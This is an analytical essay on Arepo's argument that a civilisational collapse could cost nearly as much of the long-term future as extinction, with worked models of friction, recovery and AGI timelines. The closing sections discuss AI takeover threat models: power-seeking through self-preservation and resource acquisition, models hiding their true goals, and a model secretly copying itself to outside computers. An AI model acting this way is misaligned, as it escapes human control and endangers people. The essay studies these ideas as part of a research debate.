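# What Arepo's comparison of catastrophe with extinction implies for AI risk priorities

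## How Arepo measures a collapse against extinction

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future should weigh heavily, or most, in deciding what to do now. Longtermists have worked mainly to prevent human extinction, and a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he held that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Survivors can rebuild and their descendants may go on for an enormous time, whereas extinction removes all those later lives. Anyone who accepts this has little long-term reason to spend money on preventing disasters that leave survivors.

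Arepo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), thinks this reasoning skips a step, because a collapse could leave the species alive and still ruin most of its prospects. A collapse here is a catastrophe that destroys technological civilisation but leaves survivors. Arepo developed the idea in a sequence of posts called "Courting Virgo", named after the supercluster of galaxies that humans might one day settle. The sequence began with *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* on 30 October 2022 and led to a pair of calculators in 2024. Arepo published a simpler version of the argument, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, on 19 October 2025. It also gives three conditions under which artificial general intelligence would make the argument irrelevant.

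### Recovery, flourishing and the unit of extinction

Arepo adds a more ambitious outcome to Parfit's comparison. Humanity might go extinct within decades, survive on Earth for the roughly 600 million years that the planet stays habitable, or spread between the stars for much of the life of the universe. Arepo considers the gap between the interstellar and Earthbound futures far larger than the gap between the Earthbound future and early extinction. Arepo calls becoming stably interstellar "flourishing", and this outcome accounts for almost all the value in the model, which holds the quality of each life constant.

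"Recovery" is a much lower bar. In 2022 Arepo complained that writers used the word for anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme. The 2025 essay settles on one meaning: regaining technology up to the level at which a civilisation could again destroy itself. A civilisation that has recovered is therefore back at the start of its dangerous period, with the hard part still ahead. In symbols:

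p(flourishing | collapse) = p(recovery | collapse) × p(flourishing | recovery)

Most research on collapse concerns the chance of recovery. William MacAskill, for instance, put it at 95% or more in the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, and below 90% if people have already burned the easily accessible fossil fuels. These estimates don't cover the chance of flourishing after recovery. Arepo suspects that people treat our own history as proof that the steps after recovery can be repeated, and calls that "recklessly optimistic".

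To compare disasters, Arepo takes the long-term value that would vanish if humanity went extinct today and calls it one unit of extinction. The cost of a collapse in these units is the share of the chance of flourishing that it removes:

cost = 1 − p(flourishing | collapse) / p(flourishing)

If a collapse halves the chance, it counts as a loss of half a unit, so preventing it is worth as much as preventing an extinction event that is half as likely. A change that turned a good future into a terrible one could be a loss of more than one unit, though Arepo expects most catastrophes to fall between zero and one.

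### The chance of getting through

The astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" names the period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet spread far enough to be safe. Arepo dates ours from the first nuclear explosions in 1945. If r is the annual risk of a collapse and N the number of years left in the time of perils, the chance of getting through without one is

p = (1 − r)^N

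Arepo tries three values for the risk and three for the total length of the period, subtracting the 80 years already survived.

| Annual collapse risk | 120 years of peril | 155 years | 360 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 93% | 76% |
| 0.3% | 87% | 80% | 43% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 30% | 1.1% |

(These are the percentages as Arepo prints them. The equation gives 89% rather than 87% for a risk of 0.3% over 120 years.)

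Arepo acknowledges that the inputs are rough. The 120-year figure is twice Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed for a Mars colony. The 155-year figure is based on a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave near-even odds of a self-sustaining Mars colony by 2100, and the 360-year figure reflects the two most conservative answers from five effective altruists. A Mars colony is far less than an interstellar civilisation, so 120 and 155 years may be much too short.

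For the two lower risks, Arepo adds up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley collected. The 1.6% comes from nuclear near misses. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. During the same crisis, a Soviet submarine needed the consent of three officers to launch a nuclear weapon, and one refused. Years later, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report what looked like an American strike. Arepo estimates the chance of avoiding war in each episode and multiplies these to get a 35% chance of reaching the present without a nuclear war. That works out to a risk of 1.3% a year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to account for other near misses and other dangers. The calculation assumes that a launch from the submarine would certainly have started a war and that any such war would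 count as a collapse, so 1.6% seems to be a high estimate.

### Why the next attempt would be harder

A second civilisation would face two disadvantages. It would have to live through the whole time of perils, including its own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis, whereas ours has 80 years behind it. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, made this point when separating our time of perils from all later ones. A second civilisation would also lack the easy resources that the first one used. Arepo's word for this is friction: the factor by which each collapse lengthens the next civilisation's technological development. For the k-th civilisation, with ours as the first and N now standing for the full length of the period, the equation becomes

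p = (1 − r)^(N × friction^(k−1))

Arepo illustrates friction with a civilisation that gets all its food from a very tall apple tree. It picks the low fruit first and builds longer and longer ladders to reach the rest. If it collapses and its ladders are lost, the next civilisation has to start without the low fruit. With a friction of 2, the first civilisation clears the lowest 100 metres, the next clears everything up to 300 metres, and the one after that clears everything up to 700.

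In a November 2025 comment on the essay, Michael Dickens objected that the parable is about recovery, since people are as well off as before once they have rebuilt the long ladders. Arepo conceded the point about the parable. The argument itself depends on scarcity continuing to slow technology after a civilisation has regained dangerous weapons, which is harder to establish than a slow early recovery.

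The physical case for friction is that civilisation loses resources in several ways. Industry permanently uses up fossil fuels and fissile material. Phosphorus and copper survive as elements, but farming washes phosphorus into the sea, and metals corrode into thinly spread particles. Arepo suggests that corrosion would disperse much of the metal ever refined within perhaps 500 years. That figure is poorly supported, because the passage Arepo quotes for it, from Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us*, describes aluminium and stainless steel parts still lying in the forest after 500 years. The estimate for recycling is easier to follow. If each round of reuse loses 5% of the metal, about half is gone after 13 rounds, or 130 years at one round per decade. Scarcity also causes more scarcity, because a slower civilisation spends longer consuming resources at a high rate before it reaches safety.

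Arepo doubts that anyone can estimate friction even to within orders of magnitude, and tries values of 1.4, 4 and 16, loosely guided by how much energy different sources return for the energy spent on them. At 1.4, later societies cope well, perhaps by relying on nuclear power or running leaner economies. At 4, a few fossil deposits remain within reach and nuclear power contributes a fair amount. At 16, most energy has to come from solar power with no gains in efficiency, or the effects of several shortages multiply.

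These factors compound at very different speeds. At 4, the third civilisation already faces a sixteenfold delay. At 1.4, the delay reaches fourfold only with the fifth civilisation and sixteenfold with the ninth. (The captions to Arepo's tables put these points at the fourth and fifth civilisations, which does not fit the equation.)

Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, pointed out that scarcity might change the annual risk too. A society with few non-renewable resources might have to become more careful to grow at all, or it might face more danger if old nuclear weapons were still usable. Arepo thought it acceptable to treat the two factors as independent for a first estimate.

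A more direct objection is that a fallen civilisation leaves refined metals behind. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have informally suggested that successors might develop as easily as we did, or more easily. Arepo accepts that there would be a windfall but expects it to be small, because gathering scrap across hundreds of miles could cost more than digging ore from a few mines, and a gap of more than a few centuries would destroy most of the scrap. Arepo also thinks a windfall cannot outweigh a burden that grows exponentially with each collapse. That argument works for the fourth or fifth civilisation but is much weaker for the second, which would reach the scrap first and matters most in the calculations below. Dickens agreed that depletion probably outweighs the windfall, but without much confidence.

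### One case worked through

The most favourable case in Arepo's table has a 0.1% annual risk and 120 years of peril. We have 40 years left, so our chance of success is 0.999^40, or 96%. A second civilisation has to survive 120 years multiplied by the friction. Arepo gives the second civilisation's chance of success for frictions of 1.4, 4 and 16. The other figures are calculated from the equation and are not Arepo's.

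| Friction | Second civilisation's chance of success | Cost of collapse, counting only the second civilisation | Cost of collapse, counting all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 89% | 0.08 units | 0 |
| 1.4 | 84% | 0.12 units | under 0.001 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.36 units | 0.32 units |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 units | 0.85 units |

All of these losses assume that recovery is certain. The smaller set also allows for third and later civilisations, which the simple comparison ignores because "success" in Arepo's equation means reaching the stars without another collapse first. This matters a great deal when friction is low. With no friction and guaranteed recovery, humanity can try again until it succeeds, so it loses nothing in the long run from a collapse. At a friction of 1.4, the early retries are still good enough to make the loss disappear. If each recovery had only MacAskill's 95% chance,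 the loss at 1.4 would be about 0.06 units, nearly all of it from the risk of never recovering, which Arepo thinks others overemphasise.

High friction makes a collapse much worse, because the retries are then worth very little. Less favourable assumptions also make it worse. At a 0.3% risk and 155 years, the loss from a collapse is about 0.13 units with a friction of 1.4 and 0.81 with a friction of 4, again counting all later civilisations. So the claim that a collapse could be nearly as bad as extinction depends heavily on friction being large, and friction is the input Arepo claims to know least about.

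Measuring a collapse in units of extinction can also mislead when the outlook is bleak, because the unit is our own chance of success, which is then small. At a 1.6% annual risk and 360 years of peril, that chance is only 1.1%, so extinction forfeits 1.1 percentage points. Even with a friction of 1.4, a collapse forfeits almost as much, about 0.98 units, which looks like very strong support for Arepo despite the small absolute loss. In the favourable case with a friction of 4, counting only the second civilisation, a collapse forfeits only 0.36 units, but this amounts to 34 percentage points. The unit is useful for ranking disasters under a single set of beliefs, but not for comparing losses across different ones.

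### What the calculators gave in 2024

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (Arepo, 2024) describes two calculators that model repeated collapses directly but leave out AI as a separate factor. In the simple one, the user sets the probability of moving between a few states, such as preindustrial, industrial and multiplanetary, and the program calculates the chance of ever becoming interstellar from each. It uses averages over all the civilisations that might pass through a state. The full calculator has about 65 parameters and lets the probabilities change with each collapse and each year of progress. In both, a civilisation that collapses can go extinct before it recovers.

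Arepo ran the simple calculator once and the full one twice, with pessimistic and optimistic inputs. David Denkenberger supplied another set of inputs for the full version. He co-founded ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

| Calculator and inputs | Chance of becoming interstellar now | Chance after a fall to a preindustrial state | Cost of that fall | Cost of a fall to an industrial state |
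|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Arepo | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 units | 0.48 units |
| Full, Arepo's pessimistic inputs | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 units | 0.35 units |
| Full, Arepo's optimistic inputs | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.17 units | 0.02 units |
| Full, Denkenberger's inputs | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.27 units | 0.09 units |

"Industrial" here means technology like that of the first industrial revolution, before anyone can build weapons that threaten civilisation. How far society falls matters most under optimistic assumptions. On Denkenberger's inputs, a fall to the preindustrial level is three times as bad as a fall to the industrial one, while on Arepo's pessimistic inputs the two are fairly close.

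Arepo warns against taking any single output seriously, writing that the inputs are "ultimately, pulled out of one's butt", and says that the pessimistic set is nearer to a best guess. The optimistic set represents what Arepo considers the usual longtermist view, that rebuilding would be fairly easy at least the first time. Even in this set, a fall to a preindustrial state counts as 0.17 of an extinction, so it would matter as much as extinction if it were about six times as likely. How severe a collapse looks also depends on the measure. In units of extinction, Denkenberger's preindustrial collapse is much milder than the one in Arepo's pessimistic run, at 0.27 against 0.44, but both lower the chance of reaching the stars by about 17 percentage points.

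## 2024: why the calculators left AI out

Arepo built both calculators around recurring dangers. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases threaten a civilisation every year that it has them, and they could bring down its successors in much the same way. In the 2024 post, Arepo calls AI "unique among threats" because it does not fit this pattern. Arepo expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, to lead quickly to one of three outcomes. It could drive humanity extinct, it could bring existential security (a state in which the risk of losing the long-term future is close to zero), or it could leave life much as before, with a powerful new tool that people could also use as a weapon.

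The calculators represent other dangers as an annual risk that builds up over a century or more. This describes AI risk poorly, because extinction or security would come soon after the invention of AGI or not at all. Arepo left AI out of the first release as a separate factor but hoped to add it later.

The plan was to divide every civilisation's history into states before AGI and states after it. Once people had developed AGI and survived, their risk of extinction from AI would be much lower in every later time of perils, and on other planets too. Arepo thinks only a benevolent AGI could make it possible to go straight from a time of perils to security. If AGI had not made people secure, their chance of doing so would therefore drop to about zero, and they would have to reach other stars more slowly.

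This plan assumes that people who survive AGI once are much safer from it from then on. That is plausible while their civilisation lasts. After a collapse, their descendants might have to build AGI again without the old machines or expertise, and it is less clear why they would be safe.

### Adding AI by hand

In the meantime, Arepo suggested several workarounds. Users could raise the extinction risk in the middle and later years of our current time of perils, where most of the AI risk probably lies, or raise it for the period when people first settle other planets. They could also run the full calculator twice, once with extra extinction risk in every time of perils and once without, and attribute to AGI whatever share of the difference seemed right to them. Users who knew Python could change the code so that only our own civilisation faced extra danger when it first became multiplanetary.

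All of these add danger and none adds any benefit from AGI. A footnote fills that gap for people who expect AI to settle our fate one way or the other. They can set the chance of becoming multiplanetary to zero and raise the chance of going straight to security. (Arepo later remarked that the "multiplanetary" state could be read as "post-AGI".)

The choice of workaround can change the answer a lot. The table below starts from Arepo's inputs for the simple calculator and adds a 20% chance of extinction from AI, scaling down the probabilities of the other outcomes to make room. The 20% is invented, and the last two rows are not Arepo's results.

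| Where the extra AI risk applies | Chance of becoming interstellar now | Chance after a fall to a preindustrial state | Cost of that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (Arepo's run) | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 units |
| Our current time of perils only | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.45 units |
| Every time of perils | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.63 units |

The AI risk could be applied only to our civilisation or to every civilisation, but neither treatment suits a danger that mostly comes once. Applying it only to ours makes a collapse look milder, because it implies that the survivors' descendants never build a dangerous AGI. If the risk applies to every civilisation, a collapse looks worse. On Arepo's original inputs, a rebuilt civilisation and its successors go through an average of 2.7 times of perils, and they would face the AI risk in each one, which implies that surviving AGI gives no protection at all.

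Arepo's inputs for the simple calculator already reflected AI risk. They were loosely based on Metaculus forecasts as of 4 March 2024, including a chance of about 48% that AGI arrives by 2100 and kills more than 95% of humanity. Other forecasts gave a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 36% chance that the population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Killing 95% of people before 2100 would require such a fall, so the 48% and 36% figures can both be right only if much of the killing comes after 2100.

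Arepo's inputs are far less alarming than the 48%. Arepo put the chance that our time of perils ends in extinction at 7%, and the chance that it ends in a fall to preindustrial or industrial technology at a further 21%, counting all causes. Arepo also included a 5% chance of going straight to existential security, a route that Arepo thinks requires a benevolent AGI. The full calculator sets this chance to zero by default. The 2024 results therefore include some danger from AI, combined with other risks, but hardly any of the security it might bring.

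### A small model with AGI in it

A simple example with invented numbers shows what separate states before and after AGI could add. Suppose our civilisation has a 0.9 chance of reaching AGI before it collapses. If it collapses first, there is only one more attempt, with a 0.6 chance of reaching AGI, which allows for the possibility that people never recover. Whenever AGI arrives, it has a 0.7 chance of leading to flourishing and otherwise makes flourishing permanently impossible.

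success after a collapse = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

success now = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.672

cost of a collapse = 1 − 0.42 / 0.672 = 0.375 units

The second line includes the one-in-ten case where we collapse first and the next civilisation gets a chance to succeed. The 0.7 appears in both chances of success, so dividing one by the other cancels it. If AGI were half as likely to go well, the chance of success would fall to 0.336 now and 0.21 after a collapse. We would still lose 0.375 units in a collapse, but the absolute loss would halve from about 25 percentage points to about 13.

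So in this model, the safety of AGI affects how bad a collapse is relative to extinction only if a rebuilt civilisation would handle AGI better or worse than ours. If AGI had a 0.8 chance of going well the second time, the loss from a collapse would be about 0.29 units, and if it had a 0.6 chance, about 0.46. Believing that AGI is very dangerous is therefore not in itself a reason to think a collapse is closer to extinction, or further from it.

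The model is too simple to settle much, because it ends once AGI arrives. It leaves out Arepo's third outcome, in which AGI becomes one more tool and civilisation can still collapse afterwards. When Michael Dickens asked for explicit modelling in November 2025, Arepo listed ten things a fuller comparison would have to cover and said the old model was little help with most of them. One is whether the outcome of AGI is largely predetermined. If it is, a civilisation that built a benign AGI and later collapsed could expect its successors to build a benign one too. Another is whether AGI is a problem people solve once, or whether a safe AI only gives them "breathing space" until they create the next one. Arepo also asked whether benign AI would stop people from using powerful weapons on each other, and whether cutting nuclear arsenals would make an AI disaster less likely. These last two questions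 matter because the example treats the chance of a collapse and the safety of AGI as unrelated.

### AGI as a permanent threat

Arepo is hopeful about the far future because the risk of extinction should fall quickly as people establish more self-sustaining settlements, since a disaster on one planet need not reach the next. Arepo thinks this would protect against nearly every threat. The main exception is AI, because a hostile AGI might be able to follow people anywhere.

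In a footnote to the 2024 post, Arepo accepts that the calculators and longtermism are both irrelevant if an unaligned AGI would always be able to destroy a civilisation of any size. Something would eventually kill everyone, so people should perhaps concentrate on the short term. Even a small permanent risk leads to this conclusion. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and Arepo is counting on billions of years. A friendly AGI would not help unless it also prevented anyone from building an unfriendly one. Arepo therefore assumes that some form of AGI, or some state of the world after AGI, is stable. The calculators give no evidence for this assumption, so they are useful only to people who already accept it.

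### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo, who commented on the draft and the published post, had once thought the series quite valuable but had become "much less optimistic" about it. He argues that almost no risk is left once you set aside transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He put the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^-12, or about once in 170 billion years, and the risks from asteroids and comets (2.20 × 10^-14) and supervolcanoes (3.38 × 10^-14) lower still. The philosopher Toby Ord gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Converted to an annual risk, that is about 1.7 million times Grilo's figure, although Ord's category is wider than extinction.

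Grilo also denied that human extinction would end the story. If a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago wiped us out, he thought another intelligent species would very probably evolve. He assumed that this would take 132 million years on average and that Earth would stay habitable for another billion. The chance of no successor is then

e^(−1,000 / 132) = 0.0513%

Extinction would therefore cost the future only about 0.05% of its value, provided that the new species had prospects as good as ours.

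Grilo's third point was that human extinction caused by transformative AI would not necessarily make the future nearly worthless, because the AI systems that replaced us might have lives that matter. He therefore saw little reason to use Arepo's model and preferred ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates, such as lives saved per dollar.

Arepo replied that a low chance of direct extinction was compatible with the argument. The survivors of a nuclear war could still face natural disasters for millennia, or friction could leave them with dangerous biotechnology for thousands of years before they could return to the Moon. Grilo called this fair but thought a collapse was also extremely unlikely. He estimated a 3.29 × 10^-6 chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war would kill half of humanity before 2050, and pointed out that pandemics do not directly destroy infrastructure. He admitted he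 had not written about permanent collapse in depth.

Grilo and Arepo also used different ideas of recovery. Grilo's included regaining roughly our present chances of reaching the stars, whereas Arepo's covers only technology. Giving Grilo's kind of recovery a high probability therefore assumes away the disputed friction. Grilo's low probability of collapse is a separate and stronger point. If it is right, the loss from a collapse could be nearly a full unit and preventing one could still be a poor use of longtermist money, because collapse would be so unlikely.

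Arepo and Grilo disagreed about how far to trust such tiny numbers. Arepo was "highly sceptical" of single estimates for events about which we know almost nothing. Grilo answered that the mean limits how high the plausible values can go, so if the mean probability is 10^-10, the 90th percentile cannot be above 10^-9. That is correct, but it does not show that the mean is so low. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Ord's figure, 10^-5 a year, is right for extinction. Their mean is then at least 10^-7, about 17,000 times Grilo's estimate for nuclear war. To keep their mean as low as Grilo's, they would need to be almost certain that Ord is wrong.

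Arepo had several doubts about a successor species. It might collapse as well, it might not share our better values, and high intelligence might have evolved by an accident that never happens again. Fissile material would not return, and even after tens of millions of years there would be less fossil fuel if earlier civilisations had burned it. Arepo also expected Earth to become unfit for intelligent life within 100 to 500 million years. This last point seriously weakens Grilo's calculation, because putting those periods into his formula raises the chance of no successor from 0.05% to about 2% at 500 million years and 47% at 100 million. Grilo thought the other points were good but not very strong, and said that on priors a similarly capable species should have values as good as ours.

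In the simple calculator, Grilo accordingly gave our time of perils a 1% chance of ending in extinction and a 45% chance of leading straight to existential security, while Arepo gave 7% and 5%. With Grilo's inputs, the calculator gives a 98% chance of becoming interstellar from our current state and 96% after a fall to a preindustrial state, a loss of only 0.02 units.

### AI successors and worse values

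Arepo and Grilo largely agreed about AI successors. Arepo's definition of success covers human descendants "or whatever class of life we think has value", so a user who thinks an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one can enter an AI takeover as a direct move to existential security. A footnote lets users count the replacement of humanity as extinction, as security or, less plausibly, as business as usual. Grilo had linked to a post by Matthew Barnett, and Arepo strongly supported its philosophical position, recalling having taken an even more favourable view of conscious AI than Barnett's. Grilo added, however, that extinction caused by TAI within the next few years would be bad, because people would have too little time to plan a good transition.

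In the small model above, AI takeovers that left a valuable successor could count as successes. If half of the bad outcomes did so, the 0.7 would rise to 0.85, but the loss from a collapse would still be 0.375 units. The moral status of AI affects how much the future is worth and how bad AI takeover would be. It changes the relative loss from an earlier collapse only if valuable successors are more likely on one attempt than on the other.

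David Denkenberger raised a different problem, which is that modelling recovery from collapse leaves out other ways a catastrophe could harm the future. It could, for example, make global totalitarianism more likely or give a later AGI worse values. His first analysis of nuclear war and the long-term future had modelled recovery explicitly, much as Arepo's calculators do, but once he realised this he switched to estimating the total loss of long-term value directly. Grilo read Denkenberger's 2022 work as implying that a 10% shortfall in agriculture would reduce the value of the future by 12%, but thought the real long-term effect would be negligible.

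Arepo's calculators cannot represent this kind of harm, because they give every interstellar future the same value. A footnote suggests multiplying the value of success after a collapse by a factor for moral development, but doesn't propose a number. If success after a collapse were worth 80% as much as success without one, the loss in the small model would rise from 0.375 to about 0.49 units. A catastrophe could also do this damage without causing a collapse. For example, a war that left technology intact but made every successful future 5% less valuable would cause a loss of 0.05 units. A calculation based only on the chance of reaching the stars would not include that loss.

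## From October 2025: when AGI would make the argument irrelevant

In a short passage on AI near the end of the 2025 essay, Arepo writes that the argument is irrelevant to anyone who believes that AGI will arrive in not much more than a decade, that it will drive humanity extinct if it goes wrong, and that it will solve all our other problems if it goes well. Someone who believes all three expects humanity to be either extinct or safe soon. That leaves little time for a nuclear war to happen first, so the long-term prospects of people rebuilding after one matter much less.

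Arepo adds that the case for working on other catastrophes gets stronger as confidence in any of the three claims falls. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure that all three are true. The claims are probably not independent, since anyone who expects AGI to be extremely powerful has a reason to believe both the second and the third. Doubting one of them makes the argument relevant again, but how much harm a collapse would do still depends on friction and the other uncertain inputs.

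### Timing

If AGI is much more than a decade away, other dangers have more time to cause harm before it arrives. Arepo thinks they could then cause a greater expected loss than AGI, if the higher estimates of their annual risk are plausible. This could be true even if AGI would eventually bring either extinction or safety.

Michael Dickens found this unlikely in November 2025 and asked what range of assumptions would support it. Arepo replied with admittedly rough figures, assuming a 1% to 2% annual risk of a non-extinction catastrophe and putting the chance of one over the next 10 to 20 years at 20% to 35%. Arepo argued that if such a catastrophe also reduced the chance of flourishing by 10% or more, it would be a much bigger threat than AI on the more conservative estimates of AI risk, and a much smaller one on the most pessimistic. The 20% figure is too high, because a 1% annual risk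 gives only about a 10% chance over ten years. With that correction, and a reduction of exactly 10%, the expected loss is between 1% and 3.3% of the long-term future.

The next table shows the chance of a collapse before AGI arrives, for different waiting times. It uses the three annual risks from Arepo's essay, but the calculation is not Arepo's.

| Annual collapse risk | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
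|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 1.6% | 4.7% | 15% | 38% |

Collapse before AGI is eight to ten times less likely if AGI arrives in 3 years instead of 30. But at the highest risk estimate, 1.6% a year, even a ten-year wait leaves a 15% chance of collapse. Arepo may therefore concede too much by calling the essay irrelevant under the three conditions, at least for readers who accept that estimate.

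Arepo has doubted that AGI is close. In one Forum comment, Arepo suggested that transformative AI might have a very long tail of possible arrival dates, because its chances over the next two or three decades are closely related to its chances in this one, so failure to arrive soon would be some evidence that it will take much longer. In another, Arepo called concern about AI doom within the next few years "a niche belief" even among effective altruists, and thought it deserved to be one.

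Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, write that human-level AGI has become a "next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. A target is weaker than a forecast, but AGI on that schedule would roughly meet Arepo's first condition.

However, reaching AGI may not be enough to make the argument irrelevant. Arepo's conditions require an AI that could kill everyone or solve all our problems, and a system that only just qualifies as AGI might be unable to do either. Leibo and colleagues treat the transition from human-level AGI to superintelligence as a further stage. If that transition is slow, other dangers could still have time to cause a collapse, even if the first AGI arrives within a few years.

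*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

Short timelines weaken this route to Arepo's conclusion but do not remove it for anyone who also gives some weight to a long delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 65% chance that a decisive AGI arrives within three years, and that otherwise it takes 30. At a 1.6% annual risk of collapse, the overall chance of a collapse before AGI is about 16%, and four-fifths of this comes from the case in which AGI is late. At a 0.1% annual risk, the overall chance is only 1.2%.

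The other two routes do not depend on AGI being delayed. It could arrive next year and either cause a collapse or go well but leave people with most of the dangers they already had.

### Collapse caused by AI

The second condition fails if an AI disaster leaves survivors. Arepo gives two examples, an AGI that triggers a nuclear launch and one that shuts down communications. Either could destroy technological civilisation without killing everyone. Arepo argues that people might then do more good by making society less vulnerable to nuclear war, or better able to recover from one, even if AGI is close and would solve everything if it went well.

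This argument works best for accidents, because smaller nuclear arsenals would limit the harm from an accidental launch. As Arepo recognised, they would help much less if most of the danger comes from an AI that deliberately plans our destruction and is clever enough not to need existing weapons. Having fewer warheads would do little against an AI that could design a new pathogen, for example. Plans for feeding survivors would help after a nuclear or biological attack, but only if the AI then left the survivors alone. It might have to, since an AI that wrecked the power grid could also disable the data centres it ran on. If it kept running and stayed hostile, extinction could follow the collapse.

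Bensinger and colleagues argue that superintelligent AI would very probably pursue goals of its own, that those goals would very probably be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethal. If researchers build it with anything like present methods, they write, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% a reasonable number for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and said in 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Hinton's figures don't include a separate chance for an AI disaster with survivors, so we can't use them to compare that risk with the risk of extinction.

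Another Forum user had claimed that AI could be the most likely cause of death for you and your family even if you thought extinction from AI fairly improbable. Arepo called this misleading and expected "far more deaths" from events that kill between 10% and 99% of people than from events that kill more. The first range is much wider, which favours Arepo's claim, but Arepo thought the less lethal events would probably still cause more deaths if the dividing line split the range more evenly. The comment is about catastrophes in general and gives no estimates for AI.

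A disaster can also cause most of the expected deaths without causing most of the expected long-term loss. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity causes more expected deaths than a 2% chance of extinction (5% of humanity against 2%). If the disaster also leads to a collapse with 35% of the long-term loss of extinction, it causes more expected long-term loss too (3.5% of the loss from extinction, against 2%). If the collapse has only 8% of that loss, the disaster's expected loss is 0.8%, and the extinction risk causes more long-term loss.

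The same method shows how much AI-caused collapse could add to the usual concern about AI-caused extinction. The table assumes a 5% chance of each, but these probabilities are invented and the calculation is not Arepo's. The losses are for the favourable case, with a 0.1% annual risk and 120 years of peril. They come from Arepo's rounded percentages, so two of them differ by 0.01 from the earlier figures based on the equation.

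| Friction | Cost of a collapse | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from collapse | Collapse's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.08 units | 5 points | 0.4 points | 7% |
| 4 | 0.35 units | 5 points | 1.8 points | 26% |
| 16 | 0.84 units | 5 points | 4.2 points | 46% |

Someone who ignored AI-caused collapse would miss very little of the expected loss with no friction, but nearly half of it with a friction of 16. For the two dangers to matter equally, collapse would have to be about 12 times as likely as extinction with no friction, three times as likely in the middle case, and 1.2 times as likely with a friction of 16.

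All three costs count only the second civilisation and leave out AI in its future. An AI-caused collapse might be worse than this, because the survivors' descendants could build AGI again and make the same mistake. If our chance of a good AGI was 0.7 and theirs is 0.5, then at a friction of 4 the cost of the collapse rises from 0.35 to about 0.54 units, and its expected loss rises from 1.8 to 2.7 points. But people who knew that AI had destroyed the previous civilisation might be much more careful, which would lower the cost.

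### Whether AI would seek power

How AI risk divides between extinction and collapse depends partly on whether advanced AI would try to take control. Many people expect it to because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. The Forum's topic page *Instrumental convergence thesis*, last edited by Arepo in July 2025, lists self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition as the usual examples. An AI could better achieve almost any aim if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. If the thesis is right, an AI that goes wrong would have a reason to remove people from power altogether, and an accidental collapse with survivors seems less typical.

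*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), published on 23 October 2026, attacks the thesis. It follows *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay about the related claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Arepo is not an expert in the field but had recently spent 200 to 300 hours studying technical AI safety, and calls the new essay a work in progress.

Arepo argues that instrumental convergence belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was evidence, that have rarely come true. The thesis is defined so vaguely that it may not predict anything definite, and its most reasonable interpretation describes the behaviour of AI systems badly. Arepo thinks many forecasts of AI takeover still implicitly rely on it, and wants a framework with more evidence behind it. Arepo also warns that too much attention to these scenarios may reduce the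 good that effective altruists do, or even cause harm by justifying "warlike and nationalistic sentiment".

In replies to comments, Arepo illustrated the vagueness with Nick Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012), a founding paper on the subject. In the abstract, Bostrom writes that agents with many different final goals "will pursue" similar intermediate ones. Later he calls some of these goals "likely" for "almost any" intelligent agent, and in the conclusion he only warns against blithely assuming otherwise. Arepo thinks the first wording could mean near-certainty, while the last may mean only a probability above 1%, or above some even lower minimum.

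Arepo also pointed out that most of current language models' interactions are harmless or limited in ambition, and that the models mostly seem indifferent to being shut down. If models were hiding their real goals, Arepo would expect some of those goals to be harmless. A model might suddenly delete itself, for example, but Arepo knew of no such case. This counts against the idea that all capable models are secretly waiting to take over, but it is weaker evidence about future systems with different training.

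Critics made that point with an argument from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score and so tends to produce models that score well on the measure in use. A copy that secretly escaped onto other computers would be a powerful "friend on the outside", able to help the original model score well on almost any measure. Current language models may look harmless because they learned mainly from human text, but the next generation may learn much more from rewards.

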